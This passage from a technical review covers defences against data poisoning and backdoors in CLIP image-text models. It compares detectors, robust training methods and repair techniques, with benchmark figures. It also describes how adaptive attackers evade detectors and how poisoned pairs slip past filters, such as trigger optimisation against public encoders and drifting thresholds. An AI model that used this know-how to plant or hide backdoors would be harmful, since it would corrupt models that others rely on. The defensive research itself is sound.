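An attacker can also keep the pairs plausible. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on many attacks. Similarity filtering caught 97% of patch-poisoned pairs while removing about 5% of clean ones. When removing a similar share of clean pairs, it caught 26% of the pairs from BadCLIP++ and only 1% of those from C² Attack, which exploits concepts that CLIP already recognises in images.

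### How CASCADE works

CASCADE, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, uses image-caption similarity only to divide the pairs roughly at first. It then compares the captions of uncertain pairs with those of the most suspicious pairs.

The first stage uses a small network $G$ from ClipCap, an image-captioning model. $G$ converts an image's embedding $x$ into the embedding of a caption that would suit it, $\hat t=G(x)$. If the real caption has embedding $t$, the consistency gap is

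$$\Delta=\left|\cos(x,\hat t)-\cos(x,t)\right|$$

For example, the generated caption for a street photograph might have a similarity of 0.30 to the image. The caption "a busy street", with a similarity of 0.27, would then have a gap of 0.03, while "a photo of a banana", with a similarity of 0.12, would have a gap of 0.18.

CASCADE then fits a Gaussian mixture to the gaps, which treats them as coming from three overlapping bell curves. Each curve $i$ has a weight $\phi_i$, a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If curve 1 has the lowest mean, the probability that a pair belongs to it is

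$$r(\Delta)=\frac{\phi_1\,\mathcal N(\Delta\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\sum_{i=1}^{3}\phi_i\,\mathcal N(\Delta\mid\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)}$$

CASCADE accepts a pair as clean if this probability is above 0.8. The 100 pairs with the largest gaps become a reference set of presumed poison, and the remaining pairs go to the second stage.

The second stage looks only at captions. Poisoned captions name the same target, so their embeddings should be close together. For a caption $t$ and $q$ reference captions $t_1,\dots,t_q$, the nonconformity score is

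$$A(t)=1-\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\cos(t,t_i)$$

A low score means that the caption resembles the presumed poison. Each reference caption also gets a score $\alpha_i$, based on its similarity to the other references. The conformal p-value shows where the new caption would rank among them:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge A(t)\}}{q+1}$$

Suppose there are nine references, with scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20. A new caption about bananas scores 0.14. Three references score at least that much, so $p=(1+3)/10=0.4$. A caption about a street scores 0.60, higher than every reference, so $p=1/10=0.1$. With a threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, CASCADE keeps the street pair and removes the banana pair.

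A small p-value therefore clears a pair, because the test presumes that each pair is poisoned until its caption looks different enough. The guarantee is

$$\Pr(p\le\varepsilon\mid\text{poisoned})\le\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the test should on average let through at most 5% of the poisoned pairs in the second stage. It has no corresponding limit on how many clean pairs it removes.

The guarantee requires a new poisoned pair to be exchangeable with the references. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed models, explains that data are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new caption is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

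CASCADE meets this condition only approximately, because its references are the most badly mismatched pairs rather than a random sample of the poison. The scoring is also slightly asymmetric, because CASCADE compares the new caption with every reference but leaves it out when scoring the references. With only two references, this asymmetry could let through up to two-thirds of poisoned pairs at a threshold of one-third. With 100 references, the effect should be small. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage accepted as clean.

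### Results on a fixed dataset

Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE on the same nine attacks as DAO, with 0.5% of Conceptual Captions poisoned. The table compares CASCADE's averages with those of four other detectors and includes results for the two attacks on which CASCADE performed worst.

| Detector | What it looks for | False positive rate at full recall | AUROC | AUROC, clean-label | AUROC, BadCLIP |
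|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Unusually low training loss | 80.3% | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.683 |
| SafeCLIP's detection step | Risky pairs after a short warm-up training run | 61.9% | 0.700 | 0.565 | 0.719 |
| CLIPScore | Low image-caption similarity | 45.8% | 0.961 | 0.786 | 0.901 |
| DAO | Images in sparse neighbourhoods | 7.85% | 0.929 | 0.827 | 0.942 |
| CASCADE | Mismatched pairs with similar captions | 5.79% | 0.9867 | 0.945 | 0.936 |

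CASCADE had an AUROC of 0.9999 on the other seven attacks. Detection added about 12 minutes to training. After filtering, the average attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 0.12%. Accuracy on ImageNet was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% for clean training.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on pairs that the first stage had accepted, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 89% of the time, so some of those pairs must have been poisoned. As described, the second stage adds more pairs to that set without rechecking the ones already there, so it is hard to see why the success rate with both stages was only 0.26%. The additional clean pairs may have diluted the poisoned ones, but they did not test this explanation.

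The comparison with DAO is also doubtful. Huang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.999 for DAO with a ResNet-50 encoder on the patch, overlay, warping and stripe attacks. Chen and colleagues also used ResNet-50 but report values from 0.845 to 0.961. Their four values match, to four decimal places, those that Huang and colleagues measured with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' table contains the ViT-B/16 results by mistake, which could also explain why some of DAO's figures contradict each other.

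The higher poisoning rate is not a good explanation. Huang and colleagues varied the rate for the patch attack and measured AUROCs of 1.000 at 1%, 0.997 at 5% and 0.649 at 10%. DAO may therefore handle bursts of poison better than the batch calculation in the previous section suggests, at least for this trigger. On the clean-label attack, Huang and colleagues' ResNet-50 result of 0.971 is better than CASCADE's 0.945, although the two studies used different poisoning rates and training set-ups.

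### Attackers who know about the detector

Chen and colleagues also tested CASCADE against attackers who knew how it worked. These attackers designed a trigger that made images resemble the target in CLIP's embedding space, which narrows the consistency gap. In two of the three versions, they also made the captions less alike.

| Attack | AUROC | False positive rate at full recall | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after CASCADE |
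|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed trigger | 0.958 | 8.8% | 90.3% | 8.5% |
| Designed trigger, reworded captions | 0.948 | 11.0% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
| Designed trigger, new descriptions of the target | 0.939 | 11.4% | 78.7% | 11.0% |

Varied captions made the poison harder to find, but they also weakened the attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that CASCADE remained effective because the trigger targeted CLIP's embeddings, not those generated by $G$. ClipCap is public, so an attacker could optimise a trigger against both.

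Attacks with plausible pairs may be more difficult for CASCADE, because its reference set depends on finding a mismatch. *TraceGuard* takes a different approach and compares each pair with others in the dataset. One of its six measures takes the $k$ images most similar to image $i$, a set written $N_k(i)$, and checks whether their captions are similar too:

$$S(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\cos(t_i,t_j)$$

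Another measure detects phrases that recur across the dataset. TraceGuard ranks pairs on all six measures and removes those that stand out on several. Across 19 attacks, eight of them on image-text training, it caught 98.4% of the poisoned data on average and removed 5.4% of the clean data. Li and colleagues did not test it against CASCADE.

TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisoned examples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate still rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. TraceGuard also missed the poison from BadCLIP++ at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%, and the rate in web data would probably be far below 5%.

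### When the attacker changes target

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CASCADE does not immediately extend to continual training of CLIP. One reason is that its reference set is specific to one attack. If the references from one update are all about bananas and the attacker switches to aeroplanes in the next, the new captions look nothing like the references. They therefore get the lowest possible p-value, 1/101, and CASCADE labels them clean.

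Building a new reference set for each update would help, but a small attack could still go undetected if most of the references came from a larger one. If most references are about bananas, an aeroplane caption will usually score higher than all the banana references, so only the aeroplane references can raise its p-value. With four aeroplane references out of 100, the p-value is then at most 5/101, or 4.95%, and the pair passes at $\varepsilon=5\%$. The guarantee still holds because it only limits the overall share of poisoned pairs that pass to 5%, so the missed pairs can be concentrated on one target.

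CASCADE's average AUROC was 0.996 in tests with two targets and 0.990 with three. However, Chen and colleagues planted all the targets in the same dataset, so the reference set could include examples of each. They did not test a target that appeared only after CASCADE had built its reference set.

### When an update contains little poison

An update of 100,000 pairs with a poisoning rate of 0.01% contains ten poisoned pairs. Even if the first stage ranked all ten at the top, the other 90 references would be clean.

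Larger updates can have the same problem if the poisoning rate is low. In the 0.5% patch attack, the 400 pairs with the largest gaps included about 363 poisoned pairs and 37 clean ones. At 0.01%, with a fiftieth as much poison, the same range of gaps would still contain 37 clean pairs but only about seven poisoned ones. The first stage would then have to fill the rest of a 100-pair reference set with less suspicious pairs.

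Chen and colleagues tested this kind of error by deliberately mixing clean pairs into the reference set.

| Size of reference set | Share that is clean | AUROC, seven attacks | AUROC, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0.9999 | 0.936 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.985–0.990 | 0.893 |
| 50 | 80% | 0.907–0.922 | 0.875 |
| 400 | 80% | 0.984–0.991 | 0.919 |

A reference set of 50 captions still gave a useful ranking when ten of them were poisoned, which is encouraging for small updates. But no test used a reference set that was less than 80% clean, and none covered the clean-label attack. A good reference set should be hardest to assemble under that attack because the poisoned captions are accurate.

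AUROC also does not show how clean captions in the reference set affect the p-values. These captions have high nonconformity scores, so a new clean caption's score is no longer unusually high by comparison. Suppose 90 of the 100 references are clean and their scores are distributed like those of new clean captions. At $\varepsilon=5\%$, a new caption passes only if at most four references score at least as high. A new clean caption must therefore rank among the top five of 91 clean captions, which has a probability of 5/91, or 5.5%. The test would remove about 94% of the clean data, even if it ranked pairs well.

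*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) analysed this problem for ordinary conformal tests, whose references should all be normal. It found that contamination usually makes a test too cautious about rejecting its starting assumption. CASCADE starts by assuming that a pair is poisoned, so this caution makes it remove too many clean pairs.

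Their solution is to have a person label the most unusual references and remove only confirmed mistakes. In tests on image data with 5% contamination and a 1% error target, 50 labels raised the detection rate by 79%. Removing the most unusual references without checking them brought the error rate to 3.6%. In CASCADE, that kind of error would let more poison through.

A person could easily check all 100 CASCADE references, but this would leave only ten for the small update. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/11 (about 9%), so no pair could pass unless the developer set $\varepsilon$ at least that high. Pooling poisoned pairs from several updates would provide more references, but only for attacks that keep using the same target.

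### Which clean pairs get discarded

Even with a good reference set, full recall requires discarding many clean pairs. An update of 10 million pairs with a poisoning rate of 0.5% contains 50,000 poisoned pairs and 9.95 million clean ones. A false positive rate of 5.79% would discard about 576,000 clean pairs, or nearly 12 for each poisoned one. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the same false positive rate would discard 579 clean pairs for each poisoned one. A developer also can't choose the exact threshold for full recall without already knowing which pairs are poisoned.

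Removing 6% of the data doesn't necessarily hurt the model much. When Huang and colleagues used DAO to remove 10% of a patch-poisoned dataset, average accuracy across seven standard test sets went from 21.7% to 22.1%. The greater concern is that the removed pairs might include much of the new material.

The first stage may mistake correct captions of new subjects for mismatches, because an older CLIP model can give a correct caption for a new phone a low match score. Updating the encoder might help, but $G$ was trained on the original encoder's embeddings and might need retraining too.

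CASCADE's second stage can rescue such pairs if its references are poisoned, because captions about phones don't resemble captions about bananas. The risk is greatest when an update has little poison and many pictures of the phone, since those pictures could fill the reference set. CASCADE would then treat other captions about the phone as poison.

Nobody appears to have measured this for CASCADE either. The nearest evidence is about other kinds of underrepresented material. *Who's in and who's out?* found that CLIP filtering was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions, and that it removed data about some already underrepresented groups at higher rates.

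TraceGuard may be less likely to remove pairs about new subjects, since pictures of a new phone can support one another when their captions use the same name. But the repeated name might also make those pairs look suspicious. On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. The higher rate is worrying for web updates, which draw on many sources.

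### Conformal tests for changing data

Several conformal methods relax the assumption that the data distribution stays the same over time. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) weights reference examples differently to correct for a shift, but the developer must know how the distribution changed. A developer might estimate this for ordinary web content, but not for an attacker's next target. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns the weights from the data, but it is designed for time series.

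A developer could instead use p-values to check whether the references still fit. Under exchangeability, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) analyses how they depart from that pattern after a change. WATCH uses a related test to raise an alarm when exchangeability fails. Applying either to CASCADE would require a supply of confirmed poisoned pairs, since the p-values of clean pairs should not be evenly spread even if the references still fit. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) also shows that p-values can remain evenly spread after a drastic shift, so an even spread would not prove that nothing had changed.

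Automatically adjusting CASCADE's threshold would again let an attacker shift it gradually. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that a monitor's alarm rate can stay exactly on target while this happens, so a developer watching that rate would not notice the shift.

None of these methods for handling changing data or contaminated references appears to have been tested on CLIP's image-caption data. The image experiments by Bashari and colleagues came closest, but they used features from an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier and no captions.

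## Training methods that resist poison from the start

Filters miss some poisoned pairs, and a few hundred can be enough for a backdoor. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are training methods designed for data that still contains poison. Both limit how often the model trains on an image paired with its own caption, because the model learns to link a trigger with the target from poisoned pairs matched this way.

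### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from a pool

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, based RoCLIP on a difference in how quickly CLIP learns clean and poisoned pairs. Thousands of clean pairs about dogs change the encoders in roughly the same direction, so the embeddings of dog photographs and dog captions quickly move together. The clean data doesn't reinforce a poisoned pair, such as a street photograph with a banana caption, so the pair's two embeddings approach each other more slowly early in training.

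RoCLIP takes advantage of this delay by replacing each image's own caption in every third pass over the data. It keeps a pool of captions about 2% the size of the dataset and pairs each image with the pool caption whose embedding is closest. A dog photograph will probably get another caption about a dog, and the poisoned street photograph one about a street. These passes use the ordinary CLIP loss, except that $s_{jk}$ becomes the similarity between image $j$ and the caption borrowed for image $k$.

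The other passes use the real captions, because borrowed ones describe the images less accurately. Those passes still include the poisoned pairs, so RoCLIP interrupts the link between trigger and target but doesn't fully prevent it. In every pass, RoCLIP also crops, flips, recolours or blurs the images and changes some words in the captions, which often damages the trigger.

In the original tests of RoCLIP, Yang and colleagues trained models from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, 150 of which contained a patch trigger. RoCLIP cut the attack success rate from 78% to 0%. It also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.6% to 6.6%, although simple classifiers trained on the embeddings became more accurate.

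Much of the protection may come from altering the images. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, the patch attack succeeded 42.3% of the time without a defence, 0.67% with the caption pool alone and 0.33% with the alterations alone. The patch was always in the top left corner, where random cropping can easily remove it. The pool mattered more against attacks on a single chosen image, which succeeded 12.5% of the time with the alterations alone and never with the pool.

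Yang and colleagues stopped after 24 passes, partly because further training made the model easier to poison. That is a concern for a model trained continually.

### SafeCLIP: a safe set that grows

Later in 2023, the same researchers took a stricter approach with SafeCLIP, described in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023). They found that after one ordinary pass over data with 0.01% poison, the similarity scores of poisoned and clean pairs were already indistinguishable. SafeCLIP therefore tries to separate the pairs before normal training begins.

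It first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone, for five passes. Each encoder learns to give similar embeddings to similar items. For an item $i$, let $z_i^+$ be the embedding of an altered copy, and let $n_i$ be the embedding in a random pool that is closest to the original item's embedding. The loss for that item is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\,n_i\cdot z_i^+/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\,n_i\cdot z_k^+/\tau}}$$

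This groups street photographs with other street photographs and banana captions with other banana captions, without training the model to match the photographs to the captions. Using a neighbour $n_i$ instead of the item's own embedding makes it harder for triggered images to form a tight group of their own.

The model still has to learn some connection between images and captions before it can distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. SafeCLIP makes one pass over all the pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss, but at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This begins to align the images and captions in large groups of clean pairs, while a few poisoned pairs have little effect.

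SafeCLIP then fits two overlapping bell curves to the image-caption similarities. A pair enters the safe set if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the curve with the higher mean. All other pairs go into the risky set. With $D_{\text{safe}}$ and $D_{\text{risky}}$ for the two sets, training continues with

$$L_{\text{SafeCLIP}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{safe}})+L_{\text{separate}}(D_{\text{risky}})$$

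where $L_{\text{separate}}$ applies the loss $\ell_i$ to images and captions separately. The model can still learn from a risky image, but not from its pairing with a caption. After each pass, SafeCLIP ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point of the dataset. A poisoned pair that got in can drop out at the next ranking.

The number of slow passes needs careful control. When Yang and colleagues tested attacks on single images, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set with no slow pass, 0.09% with one and 6.8% with two.

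In the original tests on Conceptual Captions, the complete method cut the success of the patch attack from 100% to 0% and that of a faint overlay from 100% to 0.3%. Its ImageNet accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary training and 5.8% for RoCLIP. RoCLIP was trained for only half as many passes, which probably explains part of its low score.

One limit of SafeCLIP that matters for a stream of new data is the poisoning rate. When 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, Yang and colleagues could no longer separate out most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up. Small updates are again more vulnerable, because 300 poisoned pairs are enough to reach that rate in an update of 60,000.

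The method also needs a long training run. In the original runs, the safe set started with about 11% of the pairs in a dataset of a million. It grew by one percentage point per pass after the warm-up, reaching just over half by the end of the 48 passes. In an update of ten passes, with five spent on the warm-up, it would reach only about 16%, so the model would never learn to match most of the new images with their captions.

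### What later tests found

Huang and colleagues tested how well SafeCLIP's selection step ranks poisoned pairs at poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, well below the method's stated limit. The table compares its AUROCs with those of DAO, the group's own neighbourhood-based detector, for two image encoders.

| Trigger | SafeCLIP, ResNet-50 | SafeCLIP, ViT-B/16 | DAO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.834 | 0.859 | 0.999 |
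| Slight warping | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.999 |
| Stripes | 0.822 | 0.614 | 0.997 |
| Faint overlay | 0.570 | 0.476 | 0.999 |
| Photo filter | 0.464 | 0.618 | 0.996 |
| Clean-label | 0.469 | 0.442 | 0.971 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the ranking was useless against some triggers. The complete method may still work against them, because SafeCLIP needs only the top of its ranking to be clean at first, and AUROC measures the whole ranking. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step but did not report the attack success rate after full SafeCLIP training. However, a random ranking would let in about half of the poison by the time the safe set held half of the data.

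Chen and colleagues report weak detection scores for SafeCLIP, but several are identical to these, as some of their DAO scores were, so they may not be independent evidence.

Chen and colleagues also trained full models with RoCLIP. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 80.4% to 7.3%. BadCLIP still succeeded 47.2% of the time, while the other eight attacks averaged 2.3%. RoCLIP also lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 45.1%, compared with 59.7% for clean training.

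Mismatched captions may explain some of that drop in performance. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, point out that a single embedding for a whole image or caption misses fine details, so matching by these embeddings can pair images with the wrong captions. They propose a more detailed matching method.

In the BadCLIP++ tests by Liang and colleagues, RoCLIP kept 57% accuracy but hardly weakened the attack, while SafeCLIP stopped the attack but made the model unusable.

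Both methods are also weak against poisoned text. The *ToxicTextCLIP* attacks use fluent captions chosen to fit the attacker's purpose, which makes the mismatch with the image less obvious. The table shows the results on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. In the two backdoor attacks, the trigger is in a search query, and each succeeds if the first result is an image of the target.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
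|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen image misread, no trigger | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% |
| Backdoor with a trigger sentence | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Backdoor with a trigger word | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% |

The first row is based on only 24 images, which cannot produce a score of 64.2% in a single run, so that figure may be an average or a misprint. Even so, SafeCLIP consistently resisted these attacks better than RoCLIP did, and neither came close to the near-zero rates in the original tests on images.

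### Starting from an existing checkpoint

Yang and colleagues designed both methods for training from random weights, and neither paper reports a test that starts from an existing checkpoint. But judging by their accuracy, the later RoCLIP models that reached 45% and 57% on ImageNet started from pretrained weights.

The SafeCLIP result from Liang and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their model reached 20.9% after training on 500,000 pairs without any poison. In the original tests, SafeCLIP trained from scratch on twice as many pairs reached only 9.9%. The later model therefore probably started from OpenAI's CLIP, at almost 60%, and lost most of its ability. The warm-up is a plausible cause, because it changes each encoder separately without keeping dog photographs close to the word "dog". A small safe set might not be enough to restore that connection.

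OpenAI's model did not contain the attackers' backdoors at the start. None of these experiments covers the harder case for continual training, where the starting checkpoint has already learned the trigger.

If an earlier update taught the model to place a trigger close to "banana", the nearest caption RoCLIP finds for a new triggered image will probably be about bananas. Its matching passes would then strengthen the backdoor, even if the image's real caption were accurate. In SafeCLIP, the old backdoor would give poisoned pairs high similarity scores, which could put them in the safe set. The warm-up might weaken the backdoor first, because it trains the encoders separately, as some repair methods do, but nobody seems to have measured this in SafeCLIP.

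A clean checkpoint that encounters a new trigger already places a street photograph near captions about streets, so it can detect a mismatched banana caption without a warm-up. A developer could therefore choose the safe set immediately and avoid the damage a warm-up may cause. But correctly captioned images of a new phone could end up in the risky set, where the model would train on the images and captions without learning to connect the phone with its name.

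The developer could use a different model to choose the safe set, such as a checkpoint from before the attack. Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a related combination in which a detector divides the data and robust training then uses both parts. Clean images that the detector flagged by mistake would still contribute to training.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) considers backdoors in both a pretrained encoder and the new data, but for image classifiers. In its experiments, a detection method separated poisoned from clean images when the whole network was trainable, but not when most of the network was frozen and only a small classifier on top was trained.

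### Removing the backdoor partway through training

DIFT, the dense-group defence from Zhu and colleagues, briefly trains the model on the poisoned data and looks for poisoned examples during this early stage. It then uses those examples to fine-tune the backdoor out of the model and continues training on the remaining data.

DIFT resembles an update in which the developer trains on new pairs for a while, flags suspicious ones, repairs the model and continues training. This could take less compute than training a trial model to find the poison and then discarding that model. However, Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT only within single training runs on images without captions.

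DIFT finds the poison while the backdoor is new and the poisoned examples are still in the dataset. In continual training, a backdoor inherited from an earlier update may be well established, and a developer who trains only on new data may no longer have the pairs that created it. An archive of earlier training data would help if the developer could find the poisoned pairs in it.

The closest experiment on image-caption data shows how much unlearning depends on finding nearly all the poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP on 1.5 million pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned with a faint overlay. After eight passes over the data, they flagged the 5,000 pairs with the highest image-caption similarity, since a backdoored model should give poisoned pairs high scores, and trained the model to unlearn them. Only 368 of the flagged pairs were poisoned, so 632 poisoned pairs stayed in the training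 data, and the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time. With a warping trigger, they caught 168 poisoned pairs and the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. Giving the unlearning step more weight did not help.

*Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) tries to improve detection by first making the backdoor stronger. Its method, UBT, overfits the model to suspicious pairs so that the ones that matter most to the backdoor stand out. It then unlearns a small selection of them. In tests by Liang and colleagues, UBT barely weakened the BadCLIP++ attack. A failed repair could leave the backdoor stronger than before, so it would be safer to use a copy of the checkpoint when trying UBT during an update.

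## Checking and repairing the model after each update

Poisoned pairs that get past the filters and the training safeguards can leave a backdoor in the new checkpoint. Before releasing it, the developer can check for a backdoor and try to remove it. Four repair methods (CleanCLIP, Perturb and Recover, InverTune and GARD) require images or pairs that the developer trusts to be clean, but not the poisoned pairs, the trigger or the target.

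### Retraining on clean pairs

Because ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs often leaves a backdoor in place, CleanCLIP, from Bansal and colleagues, adds a second loss:

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda L_{\text{copies}}$$

$L_{\text{copies}}$ trains the image encoder to match each image with a heavily altered copy of it, and the text encoder to do the same with captions. Each encoder relearns to group its inputs by their content, which should weaken the link between the trigger and the target caption.

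In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) tested CleanCLIP on a ResNet-50 model using 250,000 clean pairs from Conceptual Captions. The table shows attack success rates for CleanCLIP and their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR).

| Trigger | Before repair | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Patch of stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
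| Overlay of random noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Overlay of stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Overlay of triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Overlay of lettering | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

Both repairs lowered clean accuracy from 57–59% to 53–54%.

CleanCLIP was much less effective against striped triggers than against noise triggers, probably because the alterations it makes to images resemble noise. When Singh and colleagues added stripes to those alterations, the striped trigger's success rate fell to 0.1%, but the lettering trigger still worked on 34.6% of images. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which alteration to use.

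Giving CleanCLIP's second loss up to 1,000 times its usual weight made little difference against the striped patch. Tripling the learning rate cut attack success from 89.1% to 16.8%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 55.5% to 49.8%. CleanCLIP seems to work against this trigger mainly by changing the model a lot.

### Moving the embeddings away

PAR makes a large change on purpose. It keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and measures how far the embeddings have moved from it. If $u_j$ is the new embedding of clean image $j$ and $v_j$ is the old one, both of length 1, the average squared distance is

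$$S=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert u_j-v_j\rVert^2=2-\frac2N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(u_j,v_j)$$

Training reduces the ordinary CLIP loss while increasing $S$ and the same measure for captions until each exceeds 2.15. After that, it mostly reduces the CLIP loss, which restores accuracy. At 2.15, the average cosine similarity between the new and old embeddings is about −0.08, so they are roughly at right angles.

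CLIP can keep working after such a large change because it only compares images with captions. If the outputs of both encoders rotated in the same way, every similarity would stay the same, including the one between the trigger and the target. Distance from the old model therefore doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The evidence for PAR is the measured drop in attack success. Anything that uses the old embeddings, such as a trained classifier or the captioning network in CASCADE, would probably need retraining afterwards.

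Each training step in PAR or CleanCLIP takes 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary one. PAR's ten passes over 250,000 pairs therefore take as much compute as ordinary training on 3.75 million pairs. With only 100,000 clean pairs, the striped patch still triggered the backdoor on 56.0% of images, and clean accuracy fell to 48.8%.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues try to identify the backdoor before they change the model. They first search for a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to do this is often to push images towards the attacker's target, so the category whose share of predictions rises most is the likely target. In a BadCLIP model whose target was "mushroom", that category's share rose by 97 percentage points and the next category's by two.

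The next step reconstructs a trigger by optimising a mask and a pattern so that images with the pattern match the target's caption but otherwise change as little as possible. The reconstructed trigger need not look like the real one if it activates the same behaviour.

InverTune then finds the neurons that react most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and retrains only those. If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the activations of neuron $i$ without and with the trigger, the loss is

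$$L=\sum_i(a_i-a_i')^2+\beta L_{\text{preserve}}$$

where $L_{\text{preserve}}$ penalises changes in the similarities between clean images and their captions.

The method takes about two hours on one Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU and uses 50,000 ImageNet images, though its final step needs only 64 of them. Sun and colleagues report that after repair, six attacks on a ResNet-50 model succeeded between 0.02% and 1.02% of the time, and clean accuracy was between 53.5% and 56.1%.

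These results depend on finding the right target. When Sun and colleagues gave InverTune the second-ranked category, a type of mushroom called "agaric", it still worked. With the unrelated third-ranked category, the attack succeeded 49% of the time after repair. InverTune is limited to ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which might not include a close match for a target such as a new phone.

InverTune also failed to identify the target when the poisoning rate was 0.01%. The backdoor worked on only 1.3% of images at that rate, so the failure might not matter for a single release. With continual training, however, the developer could approve a model containing a weak backdoor that later updates strengthen.

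### Searching for weak spots

GARD does not try to identify the target or reconstruct the trigger. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, instead search for small changes to clean images that move their embeddings as far as possible. If $f$ is the image encoder and $x$ is a clean image, one search looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\left[1-\cos\bigl(f(x+\delta),f(x)\bigr)\right]$$

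The limit keeps each colour value within 8 steps of the original on a scale of 0 to 255. Another search optimises a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre of the image. GARD then trains the encoder to give both altered images the same embedding as the original while reducing the ordinary CLIP loss. GARD alternates between searching and retraining.

With both searches, the BadCLIP and BadVision attacks each succeeded less than 1% of the time. Without the patch search, BadCLIP's patch worked on 99.8% of images. Without the whole-image search, BadVision, which adds a faint pattern across the image, succeeded 36.6% of the time.

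Wang and colleagues compared the four repairs on ViT-B/32 models. The averages below are calculated from their results for six attacks, and the times are for one RTX 4090.

| Repair | Clean data | Time | Average attack success | Most successful attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.7% | 99.9% (BadCLIP) | 60.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 215 minutes | 22.6% | 77.5% (BadCLIP) | 55.0% |
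| PAR | 500,000 pairs | 148 minutes | 19.3% | 43.2% (stripes) | 53.0% |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | 93 minutes | 13.1% | 55.7% (BadVision) | 58.0% |
| GARD | 20,000 labelled images | 43 minutes | 0.4% | 0.9% (stripes) | 59.9% |

InverTune did badly against BadVision because it uses a patch to look for the target, and it chose "maraca" instead of "mushroom". Wang and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing BadCLIP's patch with a pattern across the whole image. InverTune again chose the wrong target, and the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time. When they gave InverTune the right target, the success rate fell to 3.5%.

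GARD's clean accuracy is probably inflated, because the method trains on labelled ImageNet images and is also tested on ImageNet. Ordinary training on the same images, with no search for weak spots, raised the BadCLIP model's accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7%. In a separate retrieval test, GARD used 20,000 image-caption pairs instead of labelled images. It still removed the backdoors well, but average clean retrieval fell from 81.3% to 77.5%, compared with 79.7% for CleanCLIP and 80.4% for InverTune.

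Chen and colleagues also compared CleanCLIP and InverTune on the nine attacks they used to test CASCADE. CleanCLIP cut average attack success from 80.37% to 19.74%, and InverTune cut it to 0.46%. Clean accuracy fell from 58.90% to 54.32% with CleanCLIP and to 55.92% with InverTune. These attacks did not include BadVision, which helps explain why InverTune looks so much better here. Filtering the data with CASCADE before training lowered attack success even further and kept clean accuracy at 58.2%, so preventing the backdoor reduced accuracy less than removing it did.

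BadCLIP++, which CleanCLIP barely weakened in the earlier tests, is missing from the experiments on PAR, InverTune and GARD.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

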